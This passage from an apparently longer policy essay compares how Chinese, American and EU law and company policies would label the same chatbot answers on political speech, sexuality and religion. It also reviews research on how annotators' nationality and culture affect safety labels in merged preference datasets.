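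The Office of Management and Budget issued procurement guidance on 11 December 2025 and gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their procedures. Agencies must ask vendors for an acceptable use policy, documentation of the model and a way for users to report bad answers. They can request more detail on training and on tests for bias, but the guidance does not prescribe labels or require vendors to hand over their preference data. The order binds agencies and, through contracts, their suppliers. A company could comply by building a separate government version. Training one model for everyone is cheaper, however, so the order has some influence on the labels behind commercial products.

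State laws deal with narrower dangers. California's SB 243, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and adds protections for minors. New York has required a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts since November 2025. An operator can comply by adding a filter or a crisis message, without changing the training data. But a Texas law that took effect on the same day as California's bans developing an AI system with the intention of encouraging self-harm, violence or crime. Preference records that rewarded answers encouraging these acts could serve as evidence of that intention.

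Kolt and colleagues also cite California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which refer to model behavior that would amount to murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. Both laws concern severe risks from the most advanced models, not opinions about politics, sex or religion.

The federal government has challenged the states' role. In an executive order of 11 December 2025, the president told the attorney general to set up a task force to sue over state AI laws, and asked the Federal Trade Commission to explain when a state law that forces a model to alter truthful answers conflicts with federal rules on deception. The order could not repeal any state law by itself, but it put a labelling question into federal policy, namely whether correcting a model's answers for bias makes them fairer or less true.

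### What European law adds

European governments can legally restrict more speech than American ones, but no single EU list defines which speech is illegal. The Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, defines illegal content as information that breaks EU law or the law of any member state, provided the national law is compatible with EU law. EU legislation sets common minimums in a few areas, including terrorism, child sexual abuse and racist incitement. National parliaments decide much of the rest, so the same answer can be legal in one member state and illegal in another. An "illegal in the EU" label is therefore incomplete unless it also names the country.

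The act regulates services that carry or store other people's information, a description that does not quite fit a chatbot that writes its own answers. Its strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These must assess whether their services spread illegal content or threaten fundamental rights, elections, public health or minors, and must reduce those risks. In January 2026 the European Commission opened an investigation into whether X had properly assessed the risks of adding the chatbot Grok to its platform.

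A company in that position could respond by filtering outputs, restricting a feature or retraining the model. The act lists adapting algorithms as one possible remedy but leaves the choice to the company. It therefore affects training labels only if the company decides to fix the problem by changing them.

The AI Act deals with models more directly. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to document their training for regulators, including where the data came from, how they selected and cleaned it, how they looked for biases, and what they designed the model to optimise for. They must also publish a summary of the training content. The documentation covers preference data, so a European regulator could in principle learn that a developer had merged Chinese and American labels. These duties do not specify which label the developer should keep when the two conflict.

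The act also bans some practices, including manipulative techniques that cause significant harm. Its rules on data quality cover annotation and labelling, but they apply to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Ordinary chatbots are seldom classed as high-risk.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, comes closest to recommending particular safety labels. It is voluntary, and its safety chapter concerns only the most powerful models. Signatories must always address four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The code suggests measures such as cleaning the training data and fine-tuning a model to refuse certain requests. This fine-tuning would require examples of requests to refuse. American and Chinese developers would probably agree on most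 of the examples about weapons and cyberattacks, but less on those about manipulation, because OpenAI's rule about audiences is only one of several ways to define it.

The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights takes precedence over EU legislation. It protects freedom of expression, freedom of religion, privacy and equality, and allows limits on these rights only if they are set by law, necessary and proportionate. The Charter binds EU institutions, and member states when they apply EU law, but not private annotators or, in general, developers. The Digital Services Act extends some of its protection to companies' conduct by requiring online services to have due regard for users' fundamental rights when they enforce their terms. A court can use the Charter to decide whether a restriction went too far, but an annotator would struggle to use "necessary and proportionate" to choose between two answers.

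Companies that serve several countries also need to know whose law applies. Kolt and colleagues say this could depend on where the system operates, where its servers are, where the developer, deployer or user is based, and where other people affected by its actions are. They leave open whether legislators, courts, developers or users should decide. If an Irish user asks an American model, running in Finland, to write about a German politician, four countries could claim that their law applies, and a preference record would normally name none of them.

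### The missing European source

Very little public preference data was made by people in the EU to express European norms. Mistral, the French developer, has released models but not the human preference data used to train them. The German non-profit LAION led the project that produced OpenAssistant, a large open collection of ranked answers from 2023, but the project's volunteers lived all over the world and did not apply EU law.

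In *Safety Compliance*, Hu, Jing and colleagues (2025) built safety data directly from European law, but they worked in Hong Kong and used a Chinese model. They divided the AI Act and the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, into chains of related clauses. For each chain, DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote one case that the law would prohibit and one that it would permit, each with parties, facts and arguments. This produced 1,684 cases for the AI Act and 1,012 for the GDPR.

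Three doctoral students in computational linguistics and law rated 50 cases from each set. The average score for agreement with the law was above 95% in both, although on the AI Act one student gave 88.4% and the other two 99.2%. They checked about 4% of the cases, so the remaining labels depend on DeepSeek's reading of European law.

Hu and colleagues then trained a version of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B to reason about the cases, rewarding it when its verdict matched the label. They also used the trained model to turn older safety data into new scenarios under European law. The older data included Aegis2.0, SafeRLHF from the Peking University group behind BeaverTails, and an American set from OpenAI. The resulting scenarios cite European articles, but American and Chinese researchers had already chosen the kinds of behaviour to start from.

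The subject matter of the cases is a bigger limitation than where they were produced. The AI Act and the GDPR mostly regulate what organisations do with AI systems and personal data. They barely address whether a chatbot should joke about a prophet or attack a pension reform. The cases are also labelled "prohibited" or "permitted", so they cannot show which of two lawful answers a European would prefer.

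The closest example of a model trained on a European charter of values is Apertus, which comes from Switzerland, outside the EU. The universities EPFL and ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released it in September 2025. Its developers wrote a charter that draws on Swiss constitutional values, including neutrality, consensus-building and respect for the country's linguistic and cultural diversity. For contested questions, a language model scored possible answers against the charter, much as Claude ranks answers against Anthropic's constitution.

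Apertus shows that a public institution can write down its values and train a model on them without waiting for a company to do so. But its charter would probably be a poor substitute for an EU guideline, because Switzerland is not bound by the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, and France and Poland do not share the Swiss tradition of political neutrality.

Suppose a developer wants China, the United States and Europe to have equal influence, and the merged dataset contains 100,000 safety labels from China, 100,000 from the United States and all 2,696 of Hu and colleagues' cases. Europe supplies 1.3% of the labels, so the developer would have to count each European case about 37 times, which would also multiply the effect of any mistake DeepSeek made in it. If the developer left the weights alone, the model's behaviour in Europe would depend almost entirely on Chinese and American judgments,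 with a filter to catch what local law forbids.

Commissioning new data from annotators in Paris, Warsaw and Athens would be better, but the developer would still have to decide whether they should apply their own country's law, the strictest law in the union, or only the rules that all 27 members share. Applying the strictest law would impose one country's ban on the other 26, while applying only the shared rules would allow answers that are crimes in some member states. Separate labels for each country would avoid both problems, as long as the developer kept the country attached to each record during training.

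## The same request under three sets of rules: political speech, sexuality and religion

Suppose seven people each ask a chatbot for a short text in a private conversation. All are adults except a teenager who wants advice on coming out. A safety label on the answer could mean the law forbids the text, the law requires the developer to withhold it, or the company prefers not to produce it.

In China, the developer's duties matter most. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (GB/T 45654, State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025, translated by CSET) lists 31 risks for assessing a model's answers, whether or not a user could legally publish the same words. In the United States and the EU, most of the relevant laws apply to the person who publishes a text, and the company decides what its model will write.

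| Request | China | United States | European Union | Company policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account of the 1989 Tiananmen killings | No published statute names the event, but developers very likely have to keep an accurate account out | Legal | Legal | Western companies are free to answer in full |
| Satire of a serving head of state | Very likely unsafe if the target is China's leader | Legal | Usually legal, but some states have special insult offences | Companies set their own limits on harassment and defamation |
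| Essay denying the Holocaust | No specific offence, but probably a listed risk | Legal | Publishing it can be a crime in most states | Companies may refuse it everywhere |
| Coming-out advice for a gay teenager | No ban, and no mention of sexual orientation in the standard | Legal | Legal, and states may not restrict it just because it is about being gay | Companies may add safeguards for minors |
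| Explicit fiction about consenting adults | Usually illegal to distribute | Legal for adults unless obscene | Generally legal for adults | OpenAI allows some, Anthropic has banned it |
| Joke mocking a prophet | Probably unsafe as discrimination by belief | Legal | Legal in France and Ireland, a possible offence in Austria, Germany and Poland | Companies decide where mockery becomes hate |
| Neutral account of Falun Gong | Very likely unsafe, because the state has banned the movement | Legal | Legal | Western companies are free to answer in full |

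### Political speech

On 3 and 4 June 1989, Chinese troops killed hundreds of civilians, possibly thousands, while clearing protesters from central Beijing. Article 105 of China's Criminal Law punishes inciting others to subvert state power, normally with up to five years in prison, but a factual account of the killings does not obviously incite anyone. The developer's duties are broader, and an accurate account would very likely count as harming the national image or undermining social stability, both of which are listed risks.

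However, the standard does not clearly require the model to refuse the question. "What happened in Beijing in June 1989?" is a historical question, and Chinese history is among the subjects that a model must not refuse to discuss. Read literally, the standard calls for an answer, such as the official account, that avoids the listed risks. The Communist Party's 2021 resolution on its history describes a "severe political disturbance" against which the Party took a clear stand. A developer might choose a refusal or that account as the preferred response, so a Chinese dataset could contain either.

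Asking in English makes no difference, because GB/T 45654 calls for test questions in every language the service supports. Providers must also set a limit on how often a user may enter "illegal or unhealthy information" before being suspended, so someone who keeps rephrasing the question could lose access.

Chinese companies write some of these political categories into their own terms. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* compared the policies of nine developers and found risks such as "subverting state power" and "undermining national unity". It describes regulators' efforts to make companies avoid these risks as censorship. DeepSeek was the only one of the nine to serve China, the United States and the EU, and its policies covered the most categories of risk. A long list of harms may therefore reflect how many governments a company has to satisfy rather than how careful it is.

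American and European law allow the account. OpenAI wrote in February 2025 that no idea is inherently off limits for discussion and encouraged thoughtful answers to politically sensitive questions. An American annotator would have no reason to mark an accurate account unsafe.

The Chinese verdict on satire depends on the target. Article 41 of China's constitution gives citizens the right to criticise state bodies and officials, but in 2017 a court in Shandong jailed a man for "picking quarrels and provoking trouble", a broad public-order offence, after he called Xi Jinping "Steamed Bun Xi" in chat messages. A sketch portraying Xi as vain and incompetent would very likely fail the standard too. The same sketch about a foreign president would be less risky, although the standard also lists damage to anyone's reputation or honour.

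In the United States, *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988) protects even a cruel parody of a public figure unless it makes a false factual claim knowingly or recklessly. A true threat against the president is still a crime. A company can set stricter rules than the courts. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025), for example, prohibit using its services for harassment or defamation.

European law varies more. Germany criminalises disparaging the federal president, though prosecutors may pursue a case only with the president's authorisation, and has another offence that covers insults to politicians. Spain still punishes serious insults to the Crown. Poland punishes insulting the president with up to three years in prison, but in 2022 a Warsaw court dropped the case against the writer Jakub Żulczyk, whom prosecutors had charged for calling President Duda a moron. France abolished its offence of insulting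 the president in 2013, and Belgium's Constitutional Court struck down the country's law on insulting the king in 2021. An annotator in any of these countries would probably mark an ordinary comic sketch safe, but crude personal abuse would be harder to judge.

EU members have also criminalised Holocaust denial in different ways. A 2008 EU decision obliges them to criminalise condoning, denying or grossly trivialising the Holocaust under certain conditions. *Criminalizing Holocaust Denial in the EU* (Rhein-Fischer, Mensing and colleagues, 2025) compares the laws of all 27 members as of March 2025 and classifies them as follows.

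| Approach to denial | Member states |
|---|---|
| A crime for at least some Nazi atrocities, without proof of incitement to hatred | Austria, Belgium, Czech Republic, France, Germany, Hungary, Latvia, Lithuania, Luxembourg, Poland, Romania, Slovakia, Slovenia |
| A crime only with incitement to hatred or, in some states, an insult or threat | Bulgaria, Croatia, Cyprus, Greece, Malta, Netherlands, Portugal, Spain, Sweden |
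| An aggravating circumstance | Italy |
| No specific ban, only general hate-crime law | Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Ireland |

Countries in the same row may still treat the same essay differently. Poland's law covers only crimes against people who were Polish citizens at the time. Latvia's law covers Nazi crimes only if they were directed against the Latvian state. An essay that denied only the murder of Dutch Jews could therefore break German law without breaking Polish or Latvian law.

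Wording also matters under Sweden's 2024 amendment, which makes denial a crime if it is likely to incite violence against a protected group, threaten it or express contempt for it. An essay full of abuse would clearly meet that test, but one written like a dry academic article might be harder for a judge to decide. A Swedish court or a recognised international court must also have ruled on the atrocity. The law would not cover an essay denying the Tiananmen killings because no such court has ruled on them.

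In November 2026 Sweden's parliament approved, for the second time, an amendment to the constitutional laws on the press and freedom of expression (Eichner, 2026, *Sweden to Enshrine a Ban on Holocaust Denial in Its Constitution from 2027*). The amendment takes effect in January 2027, so a dataset that marked an essay "legal in Sweden" in 2023 could be out of date.

These laws mostly concern public statements. Austria, for example, punishes public denial with six months to five years in prison, or one to ten years if the statement appears in print, on the radio or in another form that reaches many people. Someone who asks a chatbot for the essay and reads it alone has probably committed no crime, but may commit one by publishing it, even from abroad. The *German Criminal Code* covers some denial published from another country if people in Germany can see it and the offender is German or earns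 a living there.

The label "illegal" is more accurate for answers a chatbot publishes itself than for a private essay, because an annotator judging the essay has to guess what the user will do with it. In November 2025, French prosecutors widened an investigation of X to include posts in which its chatbot, Grok, questioned the purpose of the gas chambers at Auschwitz.

American law protects the essay even if the user publishes it. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law against lying about military medals and refused to remove constitutional protection from speech just because it is false. A company can still refuse to write the essay, just as Meta banned Holocaust denial on Facebook in 2020.

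OpenAI treats truthfulness and objectivity as defaults that a user can override with an explicit instruction, so those rules might not justify refusing an open request for a one-sided essay. The company's ban on hateful content is a stronger ground for refusal because users cannot override it. An annotator would still have to decide whether denying a genocide is hateful in itself or only when the text attacks Jews directly.

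China has no national offence of denying the Holocaust, but an essay denying it could count as ethnic hatred, discrimination or "false and harmful information". China also has some precedent for protecting historical facts by law, since a regulation in Nanjing prohibits denying the massacre that Japanese troops committed there. All three sources in a merge could therefore mark the essay unsafe, even though American law protects it, but this would depend on American companies choosing to restrict more than their law requires.

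### Sexuality

A 16-year-old boy asks how to tell his parents he is gay. A useful answer need not mention sex, and might help him judge whether it is safe to tell them, suggest an opening sentence, and name someone he could talk to afterwards.

No Chinese statute prohibits this advice, and China removed homosexuality from its official list of mental disorders in 2001. But official attitudes are mixed. In 2017, an industry association told companies to cut "abnormal" sexual relationships, which it said included homosexuality, from online video. Those rules do not cover chatbots, but annotators may have absorbed the disapproval behind them.

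The Chinese standard, GB/T 45654, offers little help in judging the advice. It requires services suitable for minors to actively display content that benefits their physical and mental health. Two annotators could both say they were protecting minors if one approved the advice because it makes a frightened boy less isolated and the other rejected it as unsuitable for his age.

EU law is clearer about what governments may do. Hungary's 2021 child-protection law restricted content that portrayed or promoted homosexuality, gender reassignment or a gender identity different from the sex assigned at birth. On 21 April 2026, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the law broke EU rules on services and data protection, the Charter of Fundamental Rights and Article 2 of the EU treaty, which lists the union's founding values (*Values of the European Union*, press release, 2026). The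 court had never before found a separate breach of Article 2 in a case against a member state.

Member states can still decide what harms minors where no common EU rules exist. But the court objected that Hungary had assumed any portrayal of these subjects was harmful, whatever the content. Labelling guidelines have the same problem if they mark all gay content unsafe for minors. A rule against explicit sexual detail, by contrast, can apply equally to gay and straight couples.

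The judgment binds governments but not a private developer's annotators. EU anti-discrimination legislation on sexual orientation mainly covers employment, so a company might be able to use a discriminatory labelling rule without breaking EU law. Some national laws go further.

Hungary's parliament then voted by 139 to 51 on 13 October 2026 to remove the restrictions, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Hungary cuts anti-LGBT legislation* (2026). The replacement protects under-18s from material that can "seriously impair" their physical, intellectual, emotional or moral development. An annotator could still read "moral development" as justifying the old restrictions, but the court's ruling makes that reading hard to defend. Bulgaria's 2024 ban on "propaganda" about non-traditional sexual orientation in schools is vulnerable to a similar challenge.

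Euronews' *Hungary MPs vote to cut anti-LGBTQ+ legislation from Orbán-era law* (2026) traces the Hungarian restrictions to 2020, when Viktor Orbán's government barred legal recognition of transgender people's gender identity. Hungarian labels from those years are not evidence of a permanent European view.

In the United States, the First Amendment protects coming-out advice. Some states restrict how teachers discuss sexual orientation in class, but those laws do not cover a private chatbot. A company may still add safeguards for users under 18, such as encouraging them to find a trusted adult. Recording that caution as evidence that the subject is harmful would be a mistake.

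Chinese law is much stricter about explicit fiction involving consenting adults. Articles 363 and 364 of the Criminal Law punish distributing obscene material for profit and, in serious cases, without profit. Article 367 exempts medical works and literature of artistic value that contains erotic passages. It would be hard to argue that the literary exception covers a sex scene written on request by a general chatbot. In September 2025, a Shanghai court convicted two developers of the companion app Alien Chat of producing obscene material for profit, and they appealed.

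American law protects most sexual writing for adults. Under *Miller v. California* (1973), a work is obscene only if, taken as a whole, it appeals to a prurient interest in sex by community standards, depicts sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. Prosecutors rarely bring cases over text alone. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court allowed Texas to require age checks on websites with a large share of sexual material harmful to minors, so access to legal writing may depend on age.

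European countries generally allow adults to read sexually explicit fiction but limit minors' access. Germany makes it a crime to give anyone under 18 pornographic content, which can include text. A "legal for adults" label is therefore incomplete unless the developer also knows the user's age.

Company policies differ even within one country. The February 2025 version of OpenAI's rules allowed erotica and gore in appropriate contexts, according to thezvi's summary in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025 banned sexually explicit content altogether. The same lawful erotic story could therefore have opposite labels in two American datasets.

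The three systems agree most closely on sexual material involving children. China's Law on the Protection of Minors prohibits making, distributing or possessing it. In *New York v. Ferber* (1982), the US Supreme Court held that the First Amendment does not protect sexual images of real children, and a 2011 EU directive requires member states to punish such images. The laws differ more on purely written fiction. American prosecutors would usually have to prove obscenity, and the EU directive concerns visual material, but German law also punishes distributing written material.

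OpenAI's rules remove that difference for its own models. In thezvi's summary, the prohibited category contains only sexual content involving minors, which the model may not translate, summarise or otherwise transform even when the user supplies it. A developer could safely merge the three systems' verdicts on this subject if it could find them, but that would be hard in a Chinese dataset. GB/T 45654 has no separate category for children and puts all obscenity and pornography under the same risk as violence, so someone looking for child-safety examples would have to read through all the sexual and violent material.

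### Religion

A user asks for a joke portraying the Prophet Muhammad as a fool. The joke mentions no living Muslims and calls for nothing.

China has no general blasphemy law, but its Criminal Law punishes inciting ethnic hatred and publishing material that insults ethnic minorities, several of which are predominantly Muslim. The standard lists ethnic hatred and discrimination on the basis of belief. A cautious annotator would probably mark the joke unsafe, even though it ridicules a religious figure and doesn't call for discriminating against believers.

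American law allows a joke that mocks a prophet. In *Joseph Burstyn v. Wilson* (1952), the Supreme Court ruled that New York could not ban a film for being "sacrilegious". A company can still refuse to write the joke. OpenAI's ban on hateful content covers attacks on protected groups, so an annotator would need to decide whether mocking a prophet also demeans his followers. A punchline about Muslims in general would make that decision easier.

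The outcome in Europe depends on the country. Ireland abolished its blasphemy offence after a 2018 referendum, and France permits mockery of religion while punishing incitement against believers. Germany punishes defaming a religion only if it is done in a way that could disturb the public peace. Austria punishes disparaging religious doctrines or revered figures if doing so is likely to cause justified indignation.

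The European Court of Human Rights has not ruled out such laws. The court is separate from the EU, but all 27 EU members have accepted its authority. In *E.S. v. Austria* (2018), it upheld a €480 fine for a seminar speaker who had suggested that Muhammad had paedophilic tendencies. In *Rabczewska v. Poland* (2022), it ruled for a singer whom Polish courts had fined for saying that the Bible's authors were drunk on wine and smoking herbs. Neither case involved a chatbot or an ordinary joke, and annotators can't draw a simple rule from them because the setting, the wording and the risk to religious peace all matter.

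Even a neutral description of Falun Gong can be controversial. Li Hongzhi founded the movement in China in 1992, and it combines meditation and exercises with moral teaching. A balanced account would include its beliefs, the Chinese government's ban in July 1999, reports that the authorities have detained and tortured practitioners, and criticism of the movement's views on medicine.

Article 300 of China's Criminal Law makes it a crime to use a "heretical cult" to undermine the law, and courts have applied it to people who distribute Falun Gong material. The government considers the movement a cult, so a Chinese reviewer would very likely reject even a description that doesn't promote it if the description treated this as one opinion among others.

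An annotator who has only the translated list and does not know about the 1999 ban might reach the opposite verdict, marking the neutral account safe and the official denunciation unsafe. GB/T 45654 prohibits discrimination by belief and calls for models to answer questions about beliefs in China. The developer therefore needs to know the surrounding law and politics as well as the category name.

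American and European law permit the neutral account. Companies can ask for better sources or a less hostile tone, but neither legal system requires them to call Falun Gong a cult or leave out the persecution.

### Three kinds of conflict

In most of these examples, one system forbids what another allows. A developer could avoid breaking any of the rules by applying the strictest one everywhere, but the chatbot would be very limited. If it refused every request in the table that could be illegal or unsafe in any of the three jurisdictions, it would answer only the request for coming-out advice. Before Hungary changed its law in October 2026, it might have had to refuse that request too.

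The strictest-rule approach also fails when one system requires what another forbids. Hungary's old law required providers to restrict some content about homosexuality, while EU law barred Hungary from imposing that restriction. Averaging the two positions would not have satisfied either law, and the conflict ended only when the court ruled and parliament changed the Hungarian law.

A similar conflict can arise over Tiananmen. US federal agencies may buy only models that follow the government's "truth-seeking" principle, which includes historical accuracy. Omitting the killings would be hard to reconcile with that principle, but a model that described them would very likely fail the Chinese standard. A company that wanted to serve both American agencies and the Chinese public would need two versions of the answer. If it marked both the accurate and the official accounts "unsafe", its model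 would not meet the agencies' requirements and would evade a question that Chinese rules may require it to answer.

Conflicts are easiest to overlook when the systems use the same word for different things. OpenAI's Model Spec prohibits supporting extremist agendas "that promote violence". A 2017 regulation in Xinjiang, a largely Muslim region of western China, also treats wearing face-covering robes, growing an "abnormal" beard and rejecting state television as signs of extremism. The EU's 2021 regulation on terrorist content covers material tied to terrorist offences, such as material that incites or instructs people to commit them. A religious lecture encouraging women to cover their faces could therefore be labelled "extremism" in a dataset based on the Xinjiang regulation and ordinary religious speech in datasets based on the other two.

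The characteristics protected from discrimination also differ. Article 21 of the EU Charter lists sexual orientation and political opinion, which the Chinese standard does not, while the Chinese standard lists occupation and regional origin, which the Charter does not. A joke about people from Henan, a Chinese province whose residents often face prejudice, would fall into a listed category in China but might go unnoticed in Europe.

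Both lists are open-ended. GB/T 45654 includes "other types of discriminatory content", and the Charter gives its grounds as examples. A Chinese annotator may therefore mark an attack on gay people as discrimination. But a developer could write the recommended 50 test questions for the "other" category without mentioning sexual orientation. Omitting sexual orientation does not permit such attacks, but it makes the protection easier to miss.

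The rules conflict most sharply over "false information". Under the Chinese standard, developers should make answers conform better to "common scientific knowledge and mainstream perception". Official censorship affects the mainstream perception of Tiananmen, so a Chinese annotator could label an accurate account of the killings false and harmful. A French annotator could give a similar label to an essay denying the Holocaust. If a developer puts both records under "misinformation", a model trained on the merged dataset will learn to reject both the accurate account and the Holocaust denial.

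## How much annotators' own culture changes the label

Chinese, American and European rules call for different labels on the same answer. Annotators also have their own sense of what is offensive, and a label in a merged dataset doesn't show whether it reflects the rules or the annotator's own view. Researchers can separate the two influences by giving people in different countries the same texts and the same instructions.

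### The same comments in 21 countries

For *D3CODE* (2024), Davani, Díaz and colleagues recruited 4,309 people in 21 countries, including China, the United States, Germany and the Netherlands. Each person rated 40 English social media comments on a five-point scale from "not offensive at all" to "extremely offensive". Each of the 4,554 comments received ratings from at least three people in each of eight world regions. Half the raters saw a one-sentence definition of extremely offensive language, and the other half used their own.

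In a companion analysis, *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (2023), Davani, Díaz and colleagues scored the ratings from 0 to 4. Regional averages ranged from 0.80 in Oceania and the "Sinosphere" (China, Japan, South Korea and Vietnam) to 1.19 in the Arab countries. Of the 28 pairs of regions, 25 differed by more than chance would explain. The definition reduced the statistical measure of regional differences by about a fifth, so a shared guideline narrows the gap between cultures but doesn't close it. A full rulebook might narrow it further.

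Raters in China gave the lowest offensiveness scores of any country, below 0.6 on average, while those in Egypt, Brazil, India and Argentina averaged above 1.2. Davani and colleagues warn that the low scores may come from the particular group they recruited. More than two-thirds of the raters in China were aged 30 to 50, compared with less than half in every other country. All the raters also had to report good English, and English comments probably contain few insults about Chinese politics or social groups. Raters in China may not care about an insult aimed at Trump's supporters, so we can't infer from their low scores how they would label an account of the Tiananmen killings.

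Raters from different regions disagreed most about comments that mentioned religion, gender or sexual orientation. One comment asked whether growing American support for abortion and same-sex marriage changes God's law. Most raters in North America, Latin America, the Arab countries and the Indian region found it offensive, while most in Western Europe, the Sinosphere, Oceania and sub-Saharan Africa did not. But a region's verdict could depend on as few as three people, so a single comment is weak evidence of a cultural divide.

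### How much of the disagreement is national

*Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2023) compares hate speech labels from Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States. Its dataset, CREHate, contains 1,580 online posts. Five people from each country read the same definition and examples, then marked each post as hate or not, and the majority answer became that country's label.

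All five countries agreed on only 56.2% of the posts, but small groups of people disagree about hate speech even when they come from the same place. To measure how much nationality adds, Lee and colleagues drew two random groups of five from the 25 annotations on each post, without regard to nationality, and repeated this 100,000 times. The random groups agreed on about 81% of posts and pairs of countries on 78.8% on average, so grouping annotators by nationality added only about two percentage points of disagreement.

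Agreement varied widely between pairs of countries. Australian and British annotators agreed on 83.7% of posts, more than the random groups did, while Singaporean and South African annotators agreed on 74.0%. A developer would probably notice little difference after replacing British annotators with Australians, but replacing South Africans with Singaporeans would change about a quarter of the labels.

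### Eight usable datasets out of 1,062

Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, looked for every safety dataset that recorded both where its raters came from and demographic details such as age and gender. Of 1,062 candidates, eight qualified. For most safety data, nobody can check afterwards whether the annotators' culture affected the labels.

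Besides D3CODE and CREHate, the eight include two datasets of chatbot conversations (PRISM and DICES-990) and two of AI-generated images (DIVE and CulturalFrames). NLPositionality covers hate speech, and Severity measures how upsetting people find 66 kinds of harmful content.

| Dataset | Raters analysed | Where they lived | Differences between raters explained by culture, beyond demographics | Culturally sensitive items |
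|---|---|---|---|---|
| D3CODE | 4,309 | 21 countries, including China | 4.8% | 10.9% |
| CREHate | 1,039 | Five English-speaking countries | 1.1% | 11.1% |
| DICES-990 | 119 | United States and India | 6.5% | 13.1% |
| Severity | 1,416 | Eight countries, not including China | 3.2% | 3.0% |
| DIVE | 636 | United Kingdom and United States | None | 13.9% |
| CulturalFrames | 379 | 22 countries | 18.5% | Not calculated |
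| PRISM | 1,303 | 34 countries | 1.1% | Not calculated |
| NLPositionality | 505 | 11 countries | 2.1%, not statistically significant | 11.1%, or one item in nine |

D3CODE is the best source on mainland China, but its recruitment figures imply only between 100 and 190 raters there. *CulturalFrames* (2025) counts 40 annotators for China, but they judged whether images were stereotyped, and some may have lived abroad. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) has an unusually large number of ratings, 60 to 70 for each of 990 conversations, but only from Americans and Indians. The European Union is thinly covered too. Germany and the Netherlands are the only member states in D3CODE.

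To separate culture from other influences, Saakyan and colleagues used multilevel models, which estimate several sources of variation at once. Their starting model treats each rating as a sum:

rating = overall average + rater's usual severity + item's usual severity + remainder

Scores are higher when the rater is harsh or the comment is vicious. The researchers then added the rater's age, gender and, where available, ethnicity, to see whether these improved the predictions. Finally they added the rater's cultural zone, a group of countries with similar answers to the World Values Survey, such as "Confucian" or "Protestant Europe".

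Cultural zone improved the predictions in six of the eight datasets even after the model accounted for demographics. The exceptions were DIVE and NLPositionality, where 97% of raters belonged to one zone. Culture therefore has an effect that recruiting a mix of ages, genders and ethnic groups within one country will not capture.

The effect is also small. Across the eight datasets, zone explained an average of 4.6% of the differences in severity between raters. Without CulturalFrames, the average is 2.7%. In that dataset, each culture's raters judged their own set of images, so differences between the images may have contributed to its higher figure.

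D3CODE estimates show that raters in the Confucian zone scored comments 0.19 points lower than those in English-speaking countries, and raters in Protestant Europe scored them 0.16 points higher. But two random people from the same zone would typically differ by about 0.7 points in their usual severity. Replacing one American with another could therefore easily change the labels more than replacing an American with someone from China. Davani and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by a different calculation, attributing 39.5% of the variation in ratings to individuals, 2.9% to countries and 0.7% to regions.

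An item's content affects its label at least as much as the annotator does. In CREHate, the variance between posts was about eight times the variance between raters. Most posts are clearly hateful or clearly harmless, and people in all five countries can tell which are which.

However, these averages can hide disagreements about particular topics, because the models measure only whether people in one zone are stricter overall. If Chinese raters were stricter than Americans about politics and more lenient about religion by the same amount, the two differences would cancel out and culture would appear to have no effect.

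### What "culturally sensitive" means

Saakyan and colleagues therefore also looked at individual items. They divided countries into four groups by whether their values are more traditional or secular and whether their people emphasize survival or self-expression more. An item counts as culturally sensitive if exactly one group would probably judge it unsafe. Without raters from that group, the item would go into the dataset as safe.

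For each group, the researchers estimated the probability that a majority of its members would call the item unsafe. They then multiplied one group's probability by the probabilities that the other groups would call the item safe. They classified the item as culturally sensitive if this score was above 0.5. One D3CODE comment expressed disgust at the Roman Catholic Church. All five raters in the traditional, self-expression group found it offensive, but none of the eight in the secular, self-expression group did. With those two groups alone, the score is 0.98.

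Few cases are that clear. Suppose all three raters in one group call an item unsafe, but only one of three in another group does. The score is 0.64, which is enough to count, but it would fall below 0.5 if one rater in the first group changed their vote. With so few raters, some items will pass by chance.

About 10% of items were culturally sensitive under this test. The average fell to 3.4% at a threshold of 0.7 and to 0.4% at 0.9. The 10% figure is reasonable for deciding which items to review, but it doesn't show that one label in ten is culturally wrong. The test also leaves out items on which two groups disagree with the other two, so it doesn't measure all cultural disagreement.

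The result is even weaker evidence about China. The secular, survival group, which covers much of the Confucian zone, had enough ratings on only 1,265 of the D3CODE comments, fewer than a third.

Asking a language model to imitate the missing raters did not solve the problem. Saakyan and colleagues tested four models on 7,119 items, and on D3CODE none consistently did better than a program that always answered "unsafe". In Lee and colleagues' earlier test, GPT-4 matched 80.6% of the American labels and 74.7% of the Singaporean ones. Telling it to judge whether a post was hateful "in Singapore" lowered the Singaporean figure to 73.3%. These were small or older models, and stronger ones might do better. But anyone who uses a model as the "Chinese annotator" in a merge needs to check its labels against those of people in China.

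Models were more useful for finding disputed comments. A fine-tuned model picked out culturally sensitive comments somewhat better than a simple baseline, so a developer with a limited budget could send those comments to a more varied group of annotators.

### Mistakes, unclear rules and different values

Annotators can disagree without holding different values. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three causes of disagreement. An annotator may have misunderstood the task, the guideline may be unclear, or the annotators may differ about what is harmful. The first calls for better training, the second for a clearer rule, and the third for a decision about whose values should count.

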